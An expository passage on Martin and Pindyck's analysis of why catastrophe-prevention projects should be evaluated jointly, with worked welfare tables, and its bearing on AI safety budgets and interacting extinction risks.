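Martin and Pindyck's warning against judging catastrophes one at a time applies when the dangers, or the costs of preventing them, are large compared with the whole economy.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a later date unless averted. Consumption is 1 today and would be 1 at the later date if neither happened. Welfare is −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁), where C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is consumption at the later date, so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are poorer. Averting either catastrophe takes 35 per cent of consumption at both dates.

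| Policy | Calculation | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | −(1 + 4) | −5 |
| Avert one | −(1 + 2)/0.65 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | −(1 + 1)/0.65² | −4.73 |

The best policy is to avert only one of the two catastrophes, although they are identical. People would give up as much as 40 per cent of consumption to avert either one while the other is still to come, and doing so costs 35 per cent. But they would give up only 60 per cent to avert both. Once they have paid to avert the first, they are poorer, so further sacrifices hurt more, and the future they face is no longer as poor. Averting the second is then worth only a third of their remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

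Dealing with the most pressing catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In a second example, averting catastrophe A takes a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Averting B takes a fifth and is worth three-eighths, and the same is true of C. The table scores each policy relative to doing nothing, and higher scores are better.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| B alone | 1.28 |
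| A alone | 1.33 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

A planner who chose one project at a time would prevent A first, then B, and then stop. The best choice is to prevent B and C and let A happen. Ranking projects and working down the list, as the first view recommends, fails here because paying to prevent A makes it harder to afford preventing B and C.

Many small projects can cause the same problem. If people would pay 2 per cent of consumption to avert each of a large number of small catastrophes, and averting each one costs 1.5 per cent, the best policy in the model averts only 17 of them. The usual rule of averting a catastrophe whenever the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost works when the projects are small and few. It also works if people care equally about any given percentage change in consumption, however poor they are.

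A single developer's safety spending is too small a part of the economy for this effect to matter much. It would matter to a government that spent 15.8 per cent of GDP on AI safety, the figure in Jones's starting case, and also had to prevent pandemics and nuclear war.

Extinction risks affect each other in the opposite way. In Martin and Pindyck's examples, people survive every catastrophe, but the ones they don't prevent make them poorer. If either of two dangers would kill everyone, preventing one is worth more once people have prevented the other, because they are more likely to live to enjoy the benefit.

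Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction, and removing either costs 30 per cent of the value of survival. Without action, the chance of survival is 25 per cent. Removing one danger raises it by 25 percentage points, which is less than the cost of 30, so someone who judged each project alone would reject both. Removing both dangers raises the chance by 75 points for a cost of 60, so doing both projects is worthwhile.

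This effect almost disappears at the much smaller probabilities in the developer's tables. If two dangers each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, removing one makes removing the other only about 0.1 per cent more valuable. A developer with risks that low can judge its projects separately, but a society that took a high forecast of AI catastrophe seriously would have to plan for its largest dangers together.
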